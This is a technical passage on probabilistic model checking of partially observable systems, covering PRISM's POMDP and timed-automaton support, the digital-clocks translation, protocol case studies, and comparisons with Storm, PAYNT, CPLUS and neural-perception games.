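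PRISM can also exchange complete models with other programs. An older text format, which PRISM's *Explicit Model Files* describes, puts an observation number on each transition. The example there has a random toss that leads to one of three states with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. All three carry the observation number 1, and the strategy must guess which one occurred. The line for the least likely outcome is:

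```
0 0 1 0.1 1 toss
```

The numbers give the starting state, the choice, the next state, the probability and the observation. PRISM 4.11, released in October 2026, added a text format, `.pexp`, that puts transitions, states, labels, rewards and observations in one file. PRISM can read this file back in, so a program that generates POMDPs doesn't have to write them in PRISM's modelling language.

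### Adding clocks

Systems in which delays matter, such as a protocol with a time-out, are better modelled with clocks than with steps. A partially observable probabilistic timed automaton (POPTA) has locations and a set of clocks, which all start at zero and advance at the same rate. An invariant limits how long the system may stay in a location, and a condition on each action determines when it is available. Taking an action moves the system to a random new location and may reset some clocks. Rewards can build up at a fixed rate while the system stays in a location, or arise when it takes an action.

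The strategy observes the exact value of every clock but only part of the location. It decides which action to take and how long to wait before taking it.

In another case study by Norman and colleagues, a processor takes 2 picoseconds to add two numbers. After each task it may enter a low-power mode, from which it takes 4 picoseconds to wake. The strategy that assigns tasks cannot observe the mode. A simplified version of the processor is:

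```
popta

observables p, x endobservables

const double sleep = 0.5;

module processor
  p   : [0..2] init 0;                // 0 free, 1 waking, 2 adding
  low : [0..1] init 0;                // 1 in low-power mode
  x   : clock;

  invariant
    (p=1 => x<=4) & (p=2 => x<=2)
  endinvariant

  [add]  p=0 & low=0 & x>=1 -> (p'=2) & (x'=0);
  [add]  p=0 & low=1 & x>=1 -> (p'=1) & (x'=0) & (low'=0);
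  [wake] p=1 & x=4 -> (p'=2) & (x'=0);
  [done] p=2 & x=2 -> 1-sleep : (p'=0) + sleep : (p'=0) & (low'=1);
endmodule
```

Once the processor has finished a task, the next addition takes 2 picoseconds if it stayed awake and 6 if it fell asleep. With `sleep` at 0.5, the average is 4. If a slower processor that always takes 5 picoseconds is also free, a strategy that could observe the mode would use it whenever the faster one was asleep, for an average of 3.5. When the mode is hidden, the best strategy is to always use the faster processor, which averages 4.

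For POPTAs, PRISM also accepts a time limit, as in `Pmax=? [ F<=10 target ]`. Norman and colleagues handle such limits by adding a clock that never resets and checking whether the system reaches the target while that clock is at most 10.

### Why clocks must be visible

States that look the same must offer the same choices, and in a timed model, waiting is one of those choices. Suppose a location's invariant is x ≤ 4. The system can wait three more time units if x is 1, but only one if x is 3. If x were hidden, these two states would look the same but offer different delays, which the definition forbids, so a hidden clock could not appear in any invariant or action condition.

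To use hidden clocks in these conditions, a modeller would have to let a second player, representing the environment, control the passage of time. The model would then be a partially observable stochastic game, and belief-based methods don't work for such games in general. Norman and colleagues left hidden clocks to future work, and visible clocks were enough for all their case studies.

### From real-valued to whole-number clocks

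Real-valued clocks give a model infinitely many states, even before accounting for beliefs. The digital clocks translation replaces these clocks with integer-valued ones, so the system can wait only for a whole number of time units.

The translation also limits the value of each clock. In the processor model, the largest number compared with x is 4, so every value above 4 has the same effect. The translation therefore stops the clock at 5, giving it six possible values. The result is a finite POMDP, which PRISM analyses with the grid of beliefs.

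The unit of time affects the size of this POMDP. If every constant in a model is a multiple of 1,000 nanoseconds, the engineer should count in microseconds, because counting in nanoseconds would give each clock about a thousand times as many values.

Norman and colleagues prove that the translation changes neither the minimum nor the maximum of a reachability probability, and the same holds for the expected reward accumulated before reaching a target. A strategy for the whole-number model also achieves the same result in real time. The theorem has two conditions:

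- Clock comparisons use only ≤, ≥ or =, and they compare a clock with a whole number, never with another clock.
- An action never resets a clock that is already zero.

Strict comparisons can fail when clocks take only whole-number values. For example, an action available only when 0 < x < 1 can never be taken.

The proof builds on an earlier theorem for timed automata with visible locations. Norman and colleagues treat each belief about the location as a location, which gives a fully visible timed automaton. It has infinitely many locations, but the earlier proof still works in that case. The condition on resets ensures that this automaton behaves like the original. Updating a belief requires knowing which clocks an action reset, and the clock values show this only if those clocks were above zero beforehand.

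Both conditions hold in the earlier example with two identical-looking locations, where hiding the location cuts the best probability from 1 to 0.5. The useful delays are the whole numbers 0 and 1, and the digital model gives the same two probabilities.

### What goes wrong when a zero clock resets

Norman and colleagues give a second example in which the reset condition fails. The system starts with clock x at zero and can stay in its starting location for up to one time unit, at a cost of 1 per time unit. It then moves with equal probability to one of two identical-looking locations, and only one of these moves resets x. Both locations offer the same two actions, one free and one that costs 1, but the action that is free in one location costs 1 in the other.

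If the system leaves immediately, x is zero in both locations whether or not x was reset, so the strategy has to guess, and the expected cost is 0.5.

Now suppose the system waits for a very short time ε before the move. Afterwards, x is zero if the move reset it and ε if it did not. The strategy can therefore determine the location from x and choose the free action, so the total cost is ε. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, the infimum of the expected cost is 0, although no strategy attains it.

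A digital clock allows only two delays in the starting location. Waiting 0 units costs 0.5 on average, and waiting 1 unit reveals the location but costs 1. The minimum expected cost with a digital clock is therefore 0.5.

This error can make verification unsound. The requirement "every strategy costs at least 0.4" would hold in the digital model, even though some real-time strategies cost almost nothing. Using a smaller unit of time reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With ten steps in each original unit, waiting one step costs 0.1, so the digital minimum falls to 0.1.

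Norman and colleagues' prototype checks both conditions before it translates a model. PRISM's manual, however, mentions only the restriction on comparisons for POPTAs, so engineers should check the resets themselves. In the processor model, the two `add` commands never reset x when it is zero, because their guard requires `x>=1`.

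## Judging the result: precision, size and other tools

Norman and colleagues tested their prototype on a PC with 8 GB of memory, using six case studies: the robot grids, two scheduling problems and three security protocols. The bounds give an exact answer in some cases but are too far apart to be useful in others.

### Scheduling

In the wireless network, two users with two slots per period lose 19.3 packets on average over 20 periods, and the two bounds agree to the precision printed. A transmitter that could see which channels were up would lose 15.9. With three users, five slots and eight periods, the average loss is between 2.00 and 2.34 packets, compared with 1.33 if the transmitter could see the channels.

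Narrow bounds can settle design questions even when the options differ very little. One such question is whether the transmitter should ever idle while packets with priorities are waiting. L. Yang and colleagues argued by hand in 2011, for discounted rewards, that it sometimes should. Norman and colleagues compared the two cases without discounting, for two periods of three slots each. With M = 48, the best expected score lies in [36.322, 36.324] if the transmitter may idle and in [36.316, 36.318] if it may not. The intervals don't overlap, so allowing it to idle helps, but by less than 0.01 points, which few engineers would think worth a more complicated strategy.

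The processor with the hidden low-power mode comes from a larger problem, in which two processors share the six additions and multiplications needed to evaluate an expression. In the version with random task times, if the faster processor has a 0.75 probability of entering low-power mode after a task, the shortest expected time is 21.29 picoseconds, compared with 20.53 if the mode were visible. At most two states in this model give the same observation, so a resolution of 4 was enough to bring the bounds within 0.001 of each other.

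### Security protocols

The NRL pump, designed at the US Naval Research Laboratory, passes messages from a low-security network to a high-security one. The high side could leak secrets back through the timing of its acknowledgements, so the pump adds random delays to them. In the model, the high side tries to leak one secret bit by waiting 2 time units before each acknowledgement if the bit is 0, and a longer time if it is 1. The low side sends some messages and guesses the bit from how long the acknowledgements take.

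If the longer delay is 16 units, the low side can guess correctly with probability between 0.940 and 0.941 using two messages, and 0.999 using 16. The pump therefore gives little protection against a delay this large unless time is short. With eight messages and a limit of 50 time units, the probability is 0.501.

The second protocol transfers information so that neither party can later deny having taken part. The sender secretly picks a number N between 1 and K, which determines how long the exchange lasts. A dishonest recipient tries to obtain the information and stop before acknowledging it. If the recipient can cheat only by stopping early, it has to guess N and succeeds with probability 1/K.

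The third protocol is David Chaum's dining cryptographers. Either one of the diners or their master has paid for dinner, and the diners want to know which without exposing a diner who paid. Each diner flips a coin and shows it only to the neighbour on the right, then announces whether the two coins they can see match. A diner who paid announces the opposite of the truth. An odd number of "different" announcements means a diner paid. Privacy requires that a diner who didn't pay can do no better than guess the payer at random from the others, which succeeds with probability 1/5 when there are six diners.

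| Protocol | M | Bounds on the attacker's best chance |
|---|---|---|
| Non-repudiation, K = 4 | 12 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Non-repudiation, K = 8 | 16 | 0.13, 0.18 |
| Non-repudiation, K = 4, recipient has a decoder | 12 | 0.438, 0.438 |
| Non-repudiation, K = 8, recipient has a decoder | 4 | 0.344, 0.520 |
| Three diners | 4 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Four diners | 8 | 0.333, 0.568 |
| Five diners | 4 | 0.25, 1.0 |
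| Six diners | 2 | 0.2, 1.0 |

If the attacker could see the whole state, every entry would be 1, because it could read the secret. The bounds prove privacy for three diners, but for six they are consistent with both perfect privacy and an observer who always identifies the payer.

The grid's bound is nearly always the loose one. With K = 4, the synthesised strategy already achieves the optimal 0.25 at M = 4, while the grid's bound is still 0.375. A later calculation showed that the strategy's 0.2 for six diners is also optimal. In cases like these, a coarse grid is enough to find the best attack, but proving that no better one exists may require more memory than is available.

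### What limits the size

The largest model in the paper, a version of the pump, has 59,287 states. With M = 2, it took 285 seconds and needed 86,832 grid beliefs. The non-repudiation model for K = 8 has only 125 states, but at M = 16 it needed more than a million grid beliefs. The number of states that share an observation matters more than the total number of states, and with six diners as many as 85 states share one. Where the bounds still differed, Norman and colleagues reported results for the highest resolution that fitted in memory. Their longest run, for the wireless network with three users and five slots, took about 24 minutes.

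### Storing only the beliefs that arise

In 2020, Bork and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the grid with an implementation in Storm, another open-source probabilistic model checker. PRISM's prototype sets up the whole grid in advance. The Storm implementation starts from the initial belief and adds a grid belief only when some sequence of actions leads to it.

Storm can also raise the resolution by itself, keeping a separate resolution for each observation and increasing it where some belief lies far from all its grid neighbours. It can stop exploring at a belief if the bounds on its value are already close or if good strategies are unlikely to reach it. Storm then assigns that belief the value it would have if the state were revealed, which keeps the upper bound valid.

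On a wireless model with two users, eight slots and packet priorities, PRISM took 503 seconds at M = 4 and Storm took 2.17 seconds. But PRISM's time covers both bounds, while Storm's covers only the bound from the grid.

On the POMDPs taken from the 2017 paper, where only finitely many beliefs can arise, Storm can instead try to list them all and solve the resulting MDP without a grid. The three approaches compare as follows for four diners:

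| Method | Beliefs stored | Attacker's best chance | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, M = 4 | about 50,000 | 0.33 to 0.79 | 20.3 |
| Storm, M = 4 | 5,126 | at most 0.79 | under 1 |
| Storm, no grid | 912 | 0.33 | 3.5 |

For six diners, PRISM ran out of memory even with 32 GB. Using a grid, Storm showed only that the chance is at most 0.84, but listing the reachable beliefs gave 0.2 in 8.47 seconds, which establishes privacy. (The model differs slightly from the 2017 one because Bork and colleagues first corrected a modelling error.) An engineer whose bounds stay too far apart should therefore check whether the list of reachable beliefs is finite before trying a finer grid.

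Even a finite list of beliefs can be too long to fit in memory. Storm ran out of memory trying to list them for the wireless network with three users, eight slots and 20 periods. PRISM's bounds on the minimum number of dropped packets were 5.54 and 6.77. Storm's refined grid raised the lower bound to 6.72 before it also ran out of memory. Both tools' bounds are valid, so together they show that the minimum lies between 6.72 and 6.77.

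Models with infinitely many reachable beliefs are harder. In one, a robot must reach a target without running out of fuel, but its moves are unreliable and it cannot observe its own position. On the smallest version, which has 208 states, PRISM failed to finish within an hour at M = 4, while Storm's refinement found the exact maximum, 0.67, within a minute. For a version with 470 states, Storm's best bounds were 0.45 and 0.58.

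In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) use a more recent version of Storm on a larger model. The model is a children's board game in which players roll a die to collect fruit before a raven arrives, and one face of the die lets them choose which fruit to pick. The players can see which types of fruit are left on the trees but not how many of each. The POMDP has 22,469 states, and the lower and upper bounds on the chance of winning are both 0.63135. Players can count what they have picked, so this equals the chance of winning when the trees are fully visible. If someone secretly steals fruit at random before the game, players can no longer work out what is left by counting. Their best chance of winning is then 0.65986, compared with 0.66574 if the trees were visible. Volk and colleagues note that Storm's support for POMDPs is still under active development.

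### Searching for small strategies

PAYNT, a tool originally built to synthesise probabilistic programs, does not use beliefs. The user fixes the number of memory states a strategy may have, and PAYNT searches for the best strategy of that size. Each strategy is a table that gives an action and the next memory state for every pair of current memory state and observation.

The number of possible tables grows very quickly with memory. In a model with four observations and four actions, there are 4⁴ = 256 strategies with one memory state, 8⁸ (about 17 million) with two, and 12¹² (about 9 trillion) with three. PAYNT avoids checking each one by building an MDP that can follow any strategy in a set and switch between them during a run. The best value in this MDP is at least as good as that of any strategy in the set, so PAYNT can discard the whole set if that value is no better than one it has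 already found. If the best behaviour in the MDP never mixes strategies, it is the best strategy in the set. Otherwise, PAYNT splits the set and examines the parts.

This search can prove that a strategy is the best with, say, three memory states, but it cannot rule out a better one with four, so PAYNT gives only the bound from the strategy. Some models also have no size at which to stop. In the "check" and "sim" model with x = 2/3, a longer list of actions can improve on any given strategy.

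*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of PRISM, Storm and PAYNT from a 2023 comparison of verification tools. Its many authors include Parker and developers of Storm and PAYNT. They gave each tool a different model because they thought a direct comparison of such different methods would be misleading. Each run was limited to one hour and 32 GB of memory.

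The PRISM test used a 4×4 robot grid on which each move fails with probability 0.3. The bounds generally tightened as M rose, although M = 3 gave tighter bounds than neighbouring values. Above M = 11, PRISM ran out of time or memory. Storm ran out of memory at resolutions above 5 on a larger version of the refuelling model.

The test of PAYNT used a 4×4 grid with obstacles to avoid, where a move fails with probability 0.1. Allowing some memory greatly improved the strategy, but further memory states helped less and less, and PAYNT timed out with more than five. For a model of the same kind and size, Bork and colleagues had found that the optimum lies between 0.93 and 0.94. A PAYNT user can use an upper bound like this 0.94 to judge when a strategy is good enough to stop searching.

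### Learning a strategy from samples

AI planners often handle much larger POMDPs by sampling. They simulate possible futures from the current history and recommend the action that does best on average, but they do not prove that the resulting behaviour is safe. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* describes a method called CPLUS that uses a planner to suggest a strategy and a model checker to verify it.

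CPLUS queries the planner DESPOT for the action to take after various histories. A learning algorithm based on Dana Angluin's L* groups histories that call for the same actions from then on, and each group becomes one memory state of a candidate strategy. Storm then calculates the candidate's exact probability of staying safe. If this is too low, Storm returns a set of failing runs, and CPLUS searches them for a point where the candidate's action differs from DESPOT's. It uses the difference to improve the candidate, then repeats the check.

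In the paper's worked example, a robot on a small grid must avoid certain squares, and the grid's edge, with probability above 0.7. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. The first candidate always moves right. It fails because four successful moves take the robot off the grid, which happens with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and only 0.3 is allowed. The second candidate moves right three times and then alternates between two safe squares, moving up and down. It works if the first three moves succeed, which has probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so Storm accepts it.

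*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* proves that if any strategy stays safe with probability above a threshold, some finite-memory strategy does too, so it is enough to search for finite-memory strategies. From certain beliefs, the controller can guarantee safety forever using finite memory. A run that never reaches such a belief eventually fails with probability 1. A strategy that is safe with probability above the threshold must therefore reach one of these beliefs with probability above the threshold within some finite number of steps. A new strategy can follow the old one for that many steps and then switch to a finite-memory strategy that guarantees safety from those beliefs.

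Any strategy that CPLUS returns is certified, even though it came from sampling. But CPLUS is certain to finish only if DESPOT's recommendations form a finite-memory strategy that meets the safety requirement with some margin. If CPLUS fails, there may still be a safe strategy that DESPOT didn't find. Like PAYNT, CPLUS cannot show that no strategy meets the requirement.

### Neural perception and an informed opponent

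All these tools assume a finite model in which each state has a known observation. But a vehicle that uses a neural network to interpret its surroundings moves through continuous space, and other people may react to what it does. Parker and his co-authors at Oxford and Glasgow extended the theory to such cases. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) models two agents with opposite goals. The first sees its surroundings only through a trained network, which sorts each situation into one of finitely many classes. The second sees everything, including what the first perceives.

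Giving the opponent full information is a worst-case assumption that also makes the problem easier to solve. If both agents had partial information, each would need beliefs about the other's beliefs. A fully informed opponent can work out the first agent's belief, so the analysis only has to track that belief.

Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides the space of situations into finitely many regions with flat sides and gives the same answer throughout each one. Yan and colleagues compute these regions from the trained network. A uniform grid would fit the regions' irregular boundaries badly.

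A belief is now a distribution over a continuous space. The program approximates this distribution with a finite list of weighted points called particles. After each step, the program moves every particle according to the model, runs the network at the new positions and keeps the particles that match what the agent perceived. It then rescales their weights, as in Bayes' rule. The agent doesn't see its opponent's action, so the update also depends on how the agent expects the opponent to play.

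The algorithm maintains a lower and an upper bound on the value of each belief and repeatedly explores where the gap between the bounds matters most. Yan and colleagues prove that the bounds at the starting belief eventually come within any chosen distance of each other. PRISM's grid has no such guarantee for maximum probabilities, but this algorithm optimises discounted rewards, which is easier.

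In one experiment, a pursuer tries to catch an evader and uses a network to identify its own cell in a 3×3 grid. Yan and colleagues trained two networks, one less accurate than the other, and computed strategies for both. In simulations with the less accurate network, the pursuer repeatedly misjudged which cell it was in and moved the wrong way. The evader exploited these mistakes, and the pursuer did considerably worse. An engineer could use the same comparison to decide whether a more accurate network is worth building.

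In the other experiment, a vehicle approaches a pedestrian who may cross the road. Yan and colleagues used a public set of street videos to train a network that takes two successive positions of the pedestrian and rates crossing as unlikely, likely or very likely. The vehicle chooses its acceleration from this rating and its own speed, and the pedestrian acts as the fully informed opponent. The computed regions show that the network generally rates crossing as unlikely when the pedestrian stands still or moves away from the road. They also show an engineer exactly where the rating changes, which testing individual examples cannot do. Yan and colleagues synthesised strategies for the vehicle from this model and simulated them.

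The theory requires discounted rewards, which suit safety requirements poorly. It also requires movements and rewards to be compatible with a division of the space into finitely many regions, and the game to have a well-defined value, which some games on continuous spaces lack. The pedestrian network receives coordinates rather than camera images, so the analysis doesn't cover errors in locating the pedestrian.
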